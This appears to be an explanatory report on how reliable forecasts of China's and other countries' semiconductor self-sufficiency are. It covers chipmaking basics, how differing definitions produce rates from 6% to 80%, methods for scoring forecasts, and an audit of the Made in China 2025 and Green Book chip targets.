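# How reliable are official and analyst forecasts of semiconductor self-sufficiency?

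## What these forecasts are and who makes them

Semiconductor self-sufficiency is the extent to which a country makes the chips it uses. Analysts usually express it as a rate, calculated by dividing domestic chip production by domestic chip demand. A country that uses $100 billion of chips in a year and makes $25 billion of them has a rate of 25%, though analysts disagree about what to count as production and demand. China has official goals for this rate. The European Union, the United States, Japan and India have related goals, mostly for domestic production or their share of world output. Banks, market-research firms, officials and think tanks publish forecasts of how far each will get, and most readers see these in the news as a percentage and a year, with little other information.

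### How a chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can carry billions of electronic switches, called transistors. Engineers design the circuit in specialised software, often using ready-made blocks licensed from firms such as Arm in Britain. A fabrication plant, or fab, prints the design onto a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 8 or 12 inches across. The fab coats the wafer in light-sensitive material, shines light through a stencil-like mask, etches away material to leave the pattern, adds new material and repeats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (2023), a primer for US legislators, an advanced logic (data-processing) chip can take more than 1,000 steps, and an average chip order takes more than four months to complete. Another plant usually cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them, and seals them in packages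 with the wiring that connects them to a device.

Few firms do all of this. Intel, an integrated manufacturer, designs and makes chips. "Fabless" firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and pay a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms, to produce them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the leading Chinese one is SMIC.

With this division of labour, a country can be strong at one stage and weak at the next. Firms headquartered in the United States took 46% of world chip-design revenue in 2021, while fabs located there had 11% of manufacturing capacity. China, by contrast, has more than 26% of world foundry capacity but only about 6% of the revenue from selling chips, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026).

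### Process nodes

Engineers name each generation of manufacturing process, or process node, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced chip. The number once measured the length of the transistor's gate, but it no longer does. The OECD's *The chip landscape* notes that below 14 or 16 nm the names reflect marketing and changes in transistor design as much as smaller transistors.

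This report defines a mature node as 28 nm or larger, but there is no industry standard. The US Commerce Department's 2023 call for subsidy applications classed 28 nm as "current-generation" and counted only larger nodes as mature. The Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking* counts 28 nm as a legacy node, and the OECD starts mature logic at 20 nm. Two forecasts of a country's "mature" share are directly comparable only if they use the same boundary.

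China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity varies widely by node. According to Federal Reserve data, in the third quarter of 2023 it had 30% of capacity at 28 nm and above, 18% between 6 and 27 nm, and none at 5 nm or below, where Taiwan had 52%. Most chips are not advanced. The Congressional Research Service reports that fewer than 5% of the roughly 170 chips in a smartphone come from nodes of 14 nm or below. A country can therefore raise its self-sufficiency rate substantially without making any chips fit for a modern AI data centre.

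### The scarce inputs: lithography and memory

Photolithography is the step that prints the pattern with light, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Mature nodes use deep ultraviolet light, while nodes of 5 nm and below rely mainly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. According to *The Lifecycle of a Semiconductor Chip*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, each of ASML's most capable machines has more than 100,000 parts and costs roughly $150 million, though that price is now dated. A country that cannot buy EUV machines has to stretch older machines beyond their intended use or develop its own. China is in that position because of export controls, which the United States widened in October 2022 to cover more of the equipment for advanced fabs.

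High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other scarce input, and it matters mostly for AI. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Huawei's Ascend, are chips that train or run AI models, and they can work only as fast as they receive data. Manufacturers therefore place the logic chip next to stacks of fast memory on a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring that connects them. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply HBM in volume. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory in computers and servers. New memory fabs cost $15–20 billion each and take several years to start up, so supply responds slowly to demand.

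The input that most limits AI chip production changes from year to year. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, follows four US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025 the bottleneck was packaging, and the four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. The bottleneck then moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly the whole supply. Over 2024 and 2025 they used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity, which left them room to outbid phone makers for more. Epoch AI expects memory to stay tight through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. A forecast of AI chip output therefore depends on which input runs out first, and even an accurate forecast of wafer output can lead to a wrong estimate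 of finished accelerators.

### Why governments and AI researchers care

Part of the motive is fear of shortages like the one in early 2022, when a lack of mature chips forced carmakers to halt some assembly lines. The larger part is fear of leverage, since a country that controls an input can refuse to sell it. The economist Piyush Akimitsu explains why this worries states more than high prices do (Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 1%, but losing the input stops production. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. China refines about 99% of the primary supply, began requiring export licenses in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. China's planners have the same worry about foreign suppliers. A central aim of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan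 that China's State Council issued in 2015, was to cut reliance on foreign firms in core technologies.

Full self-sufficiency would be very expensive. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the US chip industry's trade association, SIA, estimated that fully localised regional supply chains would have needed $0.9–1.2 trillion of extra upfront investment and $45–125 billion more in annual costs. SIA's members profit from selling across borders, so they have an interest in the result. But even a fraction of the estimated cost would explain why most governments aim for a larger share of production that is still well short of full self-sufficiency.

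People who study AI have a narrower interest in forecasts of China's domestic chip output, which help them judge how long export controls will matter. Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which comes from advanced chips. Akimitsu cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because it can be detected, counted and denied to buyers, and because very few firms produce it. Export controls on chips rest on that reasoning, and they lose force as the target country learns to make its own. Stockpiles make the effect of the controls harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US rules closed that trade.

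### Targets, forecasts and conditional projections

Three quite different statements can look identical in a headline, because each offers a percentage and a date.

A target is a figure that a government or industry body wants to reach. Made in China 2025 called for Chinese firms to meet 80% of domestic demand for high-performance computers between 2025 and 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026). Planners could set this target without believing that 80% was the most likely result. A missed target may mean that the policy failed, or that planners deliberately aimed high to spur action.

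A forecast states what someone expects to happen, but many are too vague to check. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from mid-2026, includes a projection that data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. It gives a quantity, a place and a date, so anyone with the final data can check it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) predicts that countries in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe will expand chip assembly, testing and packaging if governments and foreign investors support them. It doesn't say by how much, so almost any new plant would seem to confirm it.

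A conditional projection gives the result that would follow if something else happened. The OECD ranks economies by capacity in six types of chip, and as of September 2025 the United States was in the top five for every type except commodity memory. The OECD calculates that it would be in the top five for all six if all the upcoming US memory fabs "come to fruition". "Upcoming" covers both plants under construction and plants that are only planned. The calculation makes no allowance for delay or cancellation, and it depends on the decisions of very few companies, since Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC, Intel and Samsung account for more than 90% of planned US expansion. Because the OECD states the condition, its projection would remain valid even if half the plants never opened. Anyone who quotes the ranking without the condition turns it into a forecast, which in that case would be badly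 wrong.

### Who writes the numbers

**Planning bodies** such as China's State Council and its ministries set targets to show firms, banks and local governments which industries will get money and favourable rules, and this can change the outcome. The Congressional Research Service describes foreign companies that moved advanced production and research to China to qualify for Made in China 2025 preferences.

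Market-research firms such as TechInsights, Yole, TrendForce and Gartner count fabs, wafers and sales, and project them forward. Their customers are mostly companies in the industry, which need to know how much capacity rivals are adding before they commit to building a plant. The full data are behind a paywall, and the public sees a press release with one or two striking figures.

**Investment banks** such as Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs make forecasts for clients who trade shares. A higher Chinese self-sufficiency rate means more revenue for SMIC and less for the foreign companies that now supply China, and the banks' analysts use the rate to value these companies. They have a reason to revise their forecasts often, because clients pay for news that moves share prices.

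**Officials and think tanks** use forecasts to justify, design or criticise policy. CSIS, for example, uses its memory projection to argue for expanding domestic capacity and working with trusted partners. Trade associations use forecasts this way too, in their members' interests. Such motives can bias the forecasts.

These groups are less independent of one another than they appear, because some use the same data. The Federal Reserve takes its capacity figures from the World Fab Forecast, a database maintained by the industry association SEMI, and uses Gartner for the years before 2008. The OECD draws on SEMI and TechInsights. Akimitsu's packaging shares come from TrendForce. Official-looking reports that agree on China's capacity may all rely on the same database, in which case they would all repeat its errors.

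### How to score a forecast

In an invented example, an analyst forecasts a country's self-sufficiency rate one year ahead, four years in a row. The rate was 20% in the year before the first forecast.

| Year | Actual rate | Analyst's forecast | Analyst's error | No-change forecast | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 25% | +4 | 20% | −1 |
| 2 | 23% | 24% | +1 | 21% | −2 |
| 3 | 24% | 23% | −1 | 23% | −1 |
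| 4 | 26% | 30% | +4 | 24% | −2 |

An error is the forecast minus the actual value, in percentage points, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2023), the US Congressional Budget Office's evaluation of its own past forecasts, uses the same convention.

**Bias** is the average of the signed errors. The analyst's errors add up to +8 points over four years, a bias of +2 points, so the forecasts were too optimistic on average. Signed errors can cancel, so a forecaster who is 10 points too high one year and 10 points too low the next has no bias, even though both forecasts were far off.

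**Mean absolute error** deals with that by ignoring the signs, so it shows how far off the forecasts typically are. The analyst's misses of 4, 1, 1 and 4 points average 2.5. Unlike bias, this measure doesn't show whether the forecasts lean one way.

The **no-change baseline** predicts that the latest known value will persist. Because it takes no skill, it is a fair test of whether a forecast adds anything. In the table it has a mean absolute error of 1.5 points and comfortably beats the analyst, which is a fairly common result. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasting methods, cites research across several businesses in which half the forecasts did no better than no change. But the baseline always lags when a rate climbs steadily, and here its bias is −1.5 points. An analyst who had added a point or two of growth each year would have beaten it, and the baseline should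 be easier to beat in longer-range forecasts.

**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and results. Suppose the analyst had also claimed to be 80% sure each year that the true rate would fall within 3 points of the forecast. It did so only in years 2 and 3, or 50% of the time. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the same pattern over forty would show clear overconfidence. Calibration is not enough by itself either. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a paper on probability forecasts, restates the classic result that the Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, splits into calibration and a second part that reflects how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who answers "50%" to every question, when half of the events do happen, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which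 events are more likely.

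## Check what the self-sufficiency rate counts

Published estimates put China's self-sufficiency rate for 2020 at 6%, 16% and "around 30%". Estimates for 2024 and 2025 run from 14% to 50%. Most of this spread comes from differences in how publishers define the rate. Few print their definition next to the number, but a reader who can find the underlying dollar amounts can often redo the division and see which definition fits.

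The rate is a fraction:

Self-sufficiency rate = domestic production ÷ domestic demand × 100%

In the numerator, "domestic" can refer to the location of the factory, the nationality of its owner, or the nationality of the company that sells the chip. Production can be measured in dollars, chips or wafers. The denominator can cover every chip that factories in the country buy or only the chips that stay in the country. It can include all semiconductors or only integrated circuits (ICs), which make up most of the market but exclude optical components, sensors and simple parts such as single transistors.

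### Whose factories count

IC Insights, a market-research firm, calculated the 2020 rate by both fab location and company headquarters, and EMSNow's *China Forecast to Fall Far Short* gives the amounts. Fabs in China produced $22.7 billion of ICs, or 15.9% of the $143.4 billion Chinese market. Chinese-headquartered firms produced only $8.3 billion of those ICs, or about 6% of the market. Foreign firms, including TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung, Intel and UMC, made the rest in their Chinese plants.

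Both figures are correct. The location-based figure is a better guide to what would still be available if shipping stopped, while the headquarters-based figure is more useful for assessing the risk of sanctions, since a foreign owner may have to follow its own government's orders.

The two rates can also grow at different speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable* summarises a speech by Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and senior official of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Wei said that Chinese-owned chipmakers had grown 14.7% a year since 2016, while foreign-owned ones in China had grown 30% a year. During those years, the location rate overstated how well Chinese firms were doing.

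Careful writers mix up the fractions too. *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, Tiffert's chapter on Chinese chip policy, lists production by indigenous firms as 5.9% in 2020 and a forecast 7.5% in 2025. But in IC Insights' release, the 7.5% is the share of the *world* market produced by all fabs in China, including foreign ones. IC Insights forecast that those fabs would produce 19.4% of the Chinese market, with foreign firms accounting for more than half of that, so its forecast for Chinese firms producing in China was below 9.7%. The rise from 5.9% to 7.5% is therefore meaningless, though Tiffert's conclusion that China would miss its targets by a wide margin still holds.

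### Who gets credit for a chip's price

The self-sufficiency rate also depends on how chip design and packaging are counted. Suppose buyers in China purchase four chips for $10 each, so demand is $40. When a design firm hires a foundry, the foundry gets $4 of the $10, a packaging plant gets $1 and the design firm keeps $5.

| Chip | Made in China | Made by Chinese-owned fabs | Sold by Chinese design firms |
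|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese design, SMIC fab in China | $4 | $4 | $10 |
| Chinese design, TSMC fab in Taiwan | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| US design, SMIC fab in China | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| Samsung memory, Samsung's own fab in China | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $18 | $8 | $20 |
| Rate | 45% | 20% | 50% |

The first two columns value a foundry's work at the price the foundry charges, while the denominator uses the price the final buyer pays. A country whose chip industry consists mostly of foundries will therefore look less self-sufficient than it is. IC Insights calculated that adding a "significant markup" to the foundries' sales would raise China's forecast share of the 2025 world market from 7.5% to about 10%. The same adjustment would raise its forecast for China's home market from 19.4% to about 26%.

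The third column probably explains the highest well-known figure. Wei said in the same speech that the value share of domestic chips had risen from 13% in 2013 to 41.4% in 2022. IC Insights' headquarters rate for 2021 was 6.6%, and nothing that happened over the next year could have raised it sixfold.

Figures from Wei's other speeches may provide an answer. In December 2022 he estimated that Chinese design firms would sell RMB 534.57 billion (about $79 billion) of chips that year, according to the trade-paper report *中国集成电路设计产业仍处于高速增长期* (沈, 2022). A few months earlier he had put China's semiconductor market at $192.5 billion, as Li Panpan reported in *Wei Shaojun*. Dividing the sales estimate by the market estimate gives 41%.

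The same formula roughly reproduces Wei's later claim, in Caixin's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), that domestic chips make up half of the chips China consumes. He had projected design sales of RMB 646 billion for 2024, which The Star's *China must innovate in semiconductor design or fall behind the global market* (2024) converts to $89.1 billion. That is 49% of the $183 billion TechInsights estimates for the 2025 IC market. Wei does not state this formula in the published accounts, so it remains an inference, but two close matches make it a fairly strong one.

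Wei's rate appears to compare the sales of Chinese chip designers with the size of China's chip market. It would therefore include chips that TSMC makes for them in Taiwan and chips they sell to customers abroad. This makes it a reasonable measure of Chinese firms' commercial success, but a poor guide to how many chips China could produce if foreign foundries stopped serving it.

Even analysts who count Chinese firms' sales disagree on the total. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm, put the revenue of China's entire chip-design industry at $31.5 billion in 2022. Chen's news item *Gartner*, from the Chinese trade service JW Insights, reports the research firm Gartner's count of chip revenue for all mainland Chinese companies, including memory makers. All three totals appear below against the same $192.5 billion market.

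| Sales counted for 2022 | Amount | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese design firms, Wei's estimate | $79 billion | 41% |
| Mainland chip companies, Gartner | $45.8 billion | 24% |
| Chinese design firms, DIGITIMES | $31.5 billion | 16% |

Small companies can explain only part of the difference, though the industry association counts thousands that a research firm could overlook. Geopolitechs' *Wei Shaojun*, an account of his December 2024 speech, gives more than 3,600 design companies, of which he expected 731 to sell over RMB 100 million each that year. The other 2,900 or so therefore sold less than RMB 290 billion (about $40 billion) in total, and probably much less. The gap between Wei's and DIGITIMES' figures was already $47 billion in 2022. The rest of the gap may come from what each counts as a design firm or as chip revenue.

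Adding up sales at each stage of production gives an even higher rate. The first chip in the table brings $10 to the design firm, $4 to the foundry and $1 to the packaging plant, so the three industries report $15 of sales for a $10 chip. China's official industry total adds sales from design, manufacturing, and packaging and testing in this way. Li Panpan's report puts the total at RMB 1,045.8 billion ($153.93 billion) for 2021. Against the $192.5 billion market, that would be a self-sufficiency rate of 80%, in a year when IC Insights' location rate was about 17%. The overlap can be large. For 2022, a second report by Li lists RMB 515.62 billion for design, RMB 385.48 billion for manufacturing and RMB 299.51 billion for packaging and testing, so the last two make up 57% of the total. Some of that work is for foreign customers, so it does not count a Chinese design firm's chips twice, but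 the published totals do not separate it.

The official figure for 2020 may come from dividing industry sales by the sum of sales and imports. KrASIA's *'Made in China' chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency*, a republished Nikkei article, compares IC Insights' 16% and 6% with a domestic share of "around 30%" from the Chinese authorities. Wei's apparent method gives about 40%, based on IC Insights' market size and the design sales of RMB 381.9 billion that 沈 and 陈 (2021) report in *2022年全国工业和信息化工作会议·热点解析*. Nikkei also reports $137 billion of industry sales and $350 billion of imports, and dividing sales by sales plus imports gives 28%. Its closeness to the official figure could be a coincidence, and the authorities may have used another method altogether.

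### Value, units or wafers

A self-sufficiency rate measured in dollars weights each chip by its price. A rate measured in chips gives a part that costs a few cents the same weight as an AI accelerator that costs thousands of dollars, and one measured in wafers doesn't account for which chips are made on them.

China's industry ministry reports output in units. Output reached a record 484.3 billion units in 2025, up 85.2% from 2020, according to *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?* (Alice Li, 2026). Over the same period, the dollar value of IC production in China grew by about half, based on IC Insights and TechInsights figures. Growth in units is a poor measure of how far China has replaced expensive imports.

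A country with many mature fabs usually has a higher self-sufficiency rate when it is measured in wafers than in dollars. However, in the speech where Wei gave 41.4%, he also said that Chinese-owned chipmakers could supply 440,000 wafers a month (in 12-inch equivalents) against demand of 1.5 million, which is 29%. Both rates describe Chinese firms, but the 41.4% appears to include chips that foreign foundries made for them, while the 29% includes only their own wafers.

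Forecasts of China's share of world chip production also depend on what they count. eeNews Europe compared a SEMI forecast that China would account for 20% of global chip manufacturing in 2020 with an IC Insights forecast that it would account for 8.2% of global IC production by value in 2023. SEMI gave little background, but it tracks fab construction, which suggests its figure measures capacity. If so, the two forecasts measure different things, and both could have been right despite the large gap.

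Wafer measures usually cover only certain process nodes, and that limit matters more than the unit. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2026 that China's supply of wafers at 7 nm and below fell 92% short of demand in 2025, according to Financial News (2026). That implies China met about 8% of its demand for these wafers, while the bank put the rate for all chips at 14% in the same period.

### Reconciling 14% and 33% for 2024

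That 14% is Goldman's estimate of how much of China's 2024 semiconductor demand, by value, domestic suppliers met. Nikkei reported 33% for the same year. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) repeats Nikkei's definition, the share of domestic supply that Chinese companies provide. Both measures appear to classify suppliers by where they are headquartered, so foreign-owned fabs cannot explain the 19-point gap.

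TechInsights expected all fabs in China, including the foreign-owned ones, to make $33.6 billion of ICs in 2025, or 18% of its estimate of the market. If Chinese-owned fabs made only part of that, their share was lower, and 14% is plausible. A rate of 33% is too high on this basis, even a year later and with every Samsung and SK Hynix plant there included, so Nikkei's source must have counted something else.

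The 33% reported for 2024 could plausibly count either wafers or sales by Chinese chip companies, wherever their chips are made. Wafers would fit because Wei's numbers give 29% for a year or two earlier, and sales would fit because Gartner's count gives 24% for 2022. Nikkei cites unnamed sources and TrendForce's summary gives no unit, so it remains unclear what the 33% counts. Until that is known, the figure isn't a sound starting point for a forecast in dollars.

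Combining figures from different series is just as risky. *China accelerates chip independence push in face of Trump 2.0* (Chiang and Li) cites TechInsights and SEMI data showing a rate of 14% in 2014. That figure probably includes foreign-owned fabs, since it is close to IC Insights' location rate of 15.1% for that year. Its match with Goldman's 14% for 2024 therefore doesn't show that China made no progress in ten years.

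Some figures that circulate as "chip self-sufficiency" cover a narrower product or use a different ratio. Morgan Stanley also has a 33% figure for 2024, but it covers only AI GPUs, according to Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*. An industry official quoted by Nikkei said Chinese carmakers bought less than 5% of their chips domestically in 2021. KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* gives about 50% for 2025, but that is the domestic share of demand for blank 12-inch wafers.

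In CKGSB's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a strategist at the bank ANZ gives an 80% "substitution rate", which compares domestic production with imports. The article attributes this rate mostly to chips of 28 nm and above. If production equals 80% of imports and exports are zero, production is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%, of what the country uses.

### Where demand is

A phone factory in Zhengzhou buys chips, puts them into phones and ships most of the phones abroad. Whether those chips count as Chinese demand depends on what the number is for. BCG and SIA calculated China's share of the 2019 world chip market in three ways. It was 26% when they assigned demand by the location of the device maker's headquarters, 35% by where the device was assembled, and 24% by where the final user was.

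IC Insights put China at 36% of the world chip market in 2020, so it appears to count chips where they are assembled into devices. Counting them by where the final users are would shrink the denominator by almost a third and raise IC Insights' 15.9% self-sufficiency rate to about 23%, with no change in output. This higher rate treats all domestic output as available to Chinese users, including chips that now leave in exported phones. It is the right measure of whether China could supply its own population, but the assembly-based rate is better for judging whether its export factories could keep running.

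Customs data are a poor substitute for either. China imported $350 billion of chips in 2020, according to Nikkei, which would be 88% of the $395.7 billion that IC Insights estimated for the world IC market that year. China cannot have used that many. Some chips probably cross the border more than once, for instance when they go abroad for packaging and return, and others leave again inside devices or as chips. Dividing the $22.7 billion of domestic production by production plus imports would give 6% on the location basis, instead of 15.9%. Later data have the same problem. 熊 and 郑 (2025), in a Chinese engineering journal, cite $385 billion of IC imports in 2024, more than twice TechInsights' estimate of the entire Chinese market in 2025.

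### Two estimates of one market

Professional estimates of the denominator differ almost as much. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast a Chinese IC market of $183.0 billion for 2025. Omdia, another research firm, forecast in July 2026 that China's semiconductor market would grow 92.9% that year to $812.08 billion, according to Jiemian's *Omdia sees China semiconductor market growing 92.9% in 2026*. That implies a 2025 market of about $421 billion, 2.3 times TechInsights' figure.

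A small part of the gap arises because TechInsights counts only ICs. In TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026), ICs make up $940.2 billion of a $1,046.8 billion world semiconductor market, or 90%. Taking a tenth off Omdia's figure leaves about $380 billion, still twice TechInsights' figure. In 2021, the IC-only and all-semiconductor totals for China were close. Techlife's *Made In China Only Accounts For 6.6% Of China's Chip Market* gives IC Insights' Chinese IC market as $186.5 billion that year, against the $192.5 billion that Tiffert cites for all semiconductors.

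The location of demand probably explains more. Omdia's 2025 figure for China's market is about 52% of the world semiconductor market as Gartner measures it, while TechInsights puts China at about a quarter of world IC sales. Omdia's forecast comes from a tool for the "application market", which suggests that it assigns chips to the devices that contain them. That would bring its total closer to the assembly basis. But China's share was only 35% in 2019 even on that basis, so something else must also be raising Omdia's figure. Neither firm's public summary identifies it.

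A forecaster can't average the TechInsights and Omdia market figures, because they measure different things. It is important to divide by the same publisher's market series every time. TechInsights' production figure of $33.6 billion is 18% of its own market figure but 8% of Omdia's.

### When memory prices move the rate

Omdia's forecast for the 2026 market also changed a great deal within a year, and almost none of that change came from Chinese factories. In its second-quarter 2025 update, Omdia forecast that the market would grow 16.17% in 2025 and 13.63% in 2026, according to iTiger's *Omdia*. Applied to the firm's later figures for 2024, those rates imply a market of about $450 billion in 2026. Omdia raised its 2026 forecast to $546.5 billion in the fourth-quarter update and to $812 billion in July 2026.

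The reason is memory, as Omdia now expects Chinese memory sales to rise 262.9% in 2026 to $449.6 billion. That implies sales of about $124 billion in 2025, so memory supplies 83% of the market's growth and everything else grows by 22%. Higher prices account for much of the growth. Evertiq's *Omdia lifts 2026 semiconductor outlook as AI-driven memory constraints intensify* (2026) describes growing chip revenue from consumer devices and phones even though phone shipments are fairly flat. Gartner (2026) forecasts a similar shift worldwide, with memory rising from 27% of semiconductor revenue in 2025 to 54% in 2026.

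Suppose domestic firms sell exactly $100 billion of chips in 2026, none of them memory. Dividing those sales by each of the three Omdia forecasts in order gives a self-sufficiency rate of 22%, then 18%, then 12%. The rate falls by almost half even though domestic firms make the same chips and sell them at the same prices.

A shift in the market toward memory can lower or raise the self-sufficiency rate even if domestic firms' share of each type of chip stays the same. Suppose domestic firms supply 10% of the country's memory and 30% of its other chips. Omdia puts memory at 29% of the Chinese market in 2025 and forecasts 55% for 2026, which would lower the overall rate from 24% to 19%. If the firms instead supply 30% of the memory and 10% of the other chips, the rate rises from 16% to 21%. China now has large memory makers, including YMTC and CXMT, so the effect on its actual rate could go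 either way. Calculating separate rates for memory and other chips, or holding prices at a base year's level, avoids this distortion.

### When imports stop

Other countries' export controls can raise the rate without any rise in production. Suppose a country makes 30 units of a chip and imports 70, so its rate is 30%. If export controls cut imports to 5 and domestic output stays at 30, the rate rises to 30 ÷ 35, or 86%, even though the country has 65% fewer chips.

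The arithmetic is correct, but the denominator, which before the ban was roughly what buyers wanted, is now only what they could get. If they still want 100 units, domestic firms still meet 30% of demand, and 65% goes unmet. Nikkei's definition, the Chinese share of domestic *supply*, has the same weakness, as does any rate based on actual purchases during a shortage.

Stockpiling first distorts the rate in the other direction. In this version, buyers expect the ban and import an extra 50 units the year before it.

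| Year | Domestic output | Imports | Total supply | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trade | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Stockpiling | 30 | 120 | 150 | 20% |
| After the ban | 30 | 5 | 35 | 86% |

Domestic firms supplied 90 of 285 units over the three years, or 32%, but a newspaper could report that self-sufficiency had more than quadrupled in one year. Buyers had up to 50 units of stock in the last year, so the shortage was milder than it looks from the supply column. For chips under export controls, absolute output is more informative than the rate, and a rate averaged over several years is more informative than a single year's.

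### Questions to put to any published rate

- Does "domestic" describe where the factory is, who owns it, or who sells the chip?
- Does the numerator use fab prices or the final selling price? Does it add up design, manufacturing and packaging?
- Is the unit dollars, chips or wafers? If it is wafers, at which nodes, and is it actual output or capacity?
- Does the rate cover all semiconductors, only ICs, or one product such as AI GPUs or car chips?
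- Who estimated demand, and does it include chips that leave the country in finished devices?
- Do the numerator and denominator come from the same publisher, for the same year?
- How much of the latest change comes from memory prices?
- Did imports jump or collapse during the period, and what happened to domestic output in absolute terms?
- If someone compares the rate with a target, do both use the same definition? For Made in China 2025, that means the definition in the Green Book, the 2015 roadmap that put numbers on the plan.

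## Score China's official targets

Most of the numbers people now use to judge China's chip industry come from two 2015 documents. The State Council (2015), China's cabinet, issued Made in China 2025 in May, describing the country's manufacturing as "large but not strong". In September, an advisory committee led by a vice premier completed the technology roadmap known as the Green Book. Both documents give percentages for domestic supply, but the percentages apply to different things, and press coverage has largely treated them as the same.

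### Where the 70% came from

The best-known figures are 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* applies them to China's semiconductor consumption, as does much of the press. *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency* (Manners, 2026) treats 70% by 2025 as the earlier chip goal that China missed.

The plan's percentages cover much more than chips. Blaugher and Gordon (2025), in *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance*, describe the 70% as an economy-wide requirement for "core basic components and key basic materials". They are staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, a summary by the US technology trade group USITO, also describes an economy-wide requirement and gives parts for aerospace, communications, railway equipment and home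 appliances as examples. The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Made in China 2025* quotes the category as "core components and materials". None of these accounts gives a separate rate for chips.

Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, told reporters that China made about a third of the key components it needed and would make 40% by 2020 and 75% by 2025, according to the South China Morning Post. A reader could easily think these percentages were about chips, because he illustrated the problem with the $320 billion that China had spent on chip imports in 2018.

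Some press reports trace a 70% chip target to the 14th Five-Year Plan, which ran from 2021 to 2025, or to a State Council statement in 2020. The five-year plan can't be the origin, because the figure appeared in print in 2015. Officials may have repeated it with chips in mind in 2020, but this is unconfirmed. The safest description is that 70% was a target for components and materials in general, which later writers applied to chips.

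### What the Green Book projected

The State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into a Manufacturing Superpower published the Green Book, formally titled *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, in 2015. The first edition gives the share of domestic demand met by chips made in China as 41% in 2015, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030. The second edition, from 2017, gives 33% in 2016, 58% in 2020 and 80% in 2030. The second edition's figures come from *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (Kim and VerWey, 2019), a working paper by staff of the US International Trade Commission.

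The 2017 edition may be one reason people came to associate the 70% figure with chips. The midpoint of its rates for 2020 and 2030 is 69%, so the popular figure is close to what the revised roadmap implied for 2025, even though it is a misquotation of the State Council's plan.

Both editions gave dollar amounts, which makes them unusually easy to check. The last column is IC Insights' estimate of what happened.

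| For 2020 | 2015 edition | 2017 edition | Result (IC Insights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World IC market | $400 billion | $400 billion | $395.7 billion |
| Chinese IC market | $173.4 billion | $240.8 billion | $143.4 billion |
| Output in China | $85.1 billion | $140 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Share of Chinese demand met | 49% | 58% | 16% |

The committee was almost exactly right about the world market. Its figures for the Chinese market were 21% and 68% above IC Insights' estimate, and its output figures were about four and six times too high. Errors of that size in a five-year projection usually mean the two sides are counting different things.

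The revision lowered the starting point and raised the goal, so a planned gain of 8 percentage points in five years became 25 points in four. The starting rate fell because the drafters raised their figure for the Chinese market in 2015 from $118 billion to $166 billion. The goal rose because they projected that output would grow 21% a year from 2016 to 2020, up from 12% a year in the first edition.

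A likely source of the faster growth is the first edition, which listed sales growth of more than 20% a year until 2020 as a separate objective. The revision seems to have put that objective into the projection. The national chip investment fund, which the government planned in 2014, may also have made such growth look more attainable by 2017. The new starting figure gave no reason for greater optimism.

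### The assumptions inside the numbers

Kim and VerWey worked backwards from the 2017 edition to find out what would have to be true for its numbers to add up.

The official targets must include output from foreign-owned fabs in China. The 2017 edition put output in China at $65.3 billion for 2016. Kim and VerWey cite an estimate that all Chinese chip firms together had revenue of $24.7 billion in 2017, which would be at most 38% of that output, and they think 15% is more realistic. Including foreign-owned fabs fits poorly with the plan's aim of reducing reliance on foreign companies, since Samsung, Intel and TSMC could in principle have met the chip targets by building enough fabs in China.

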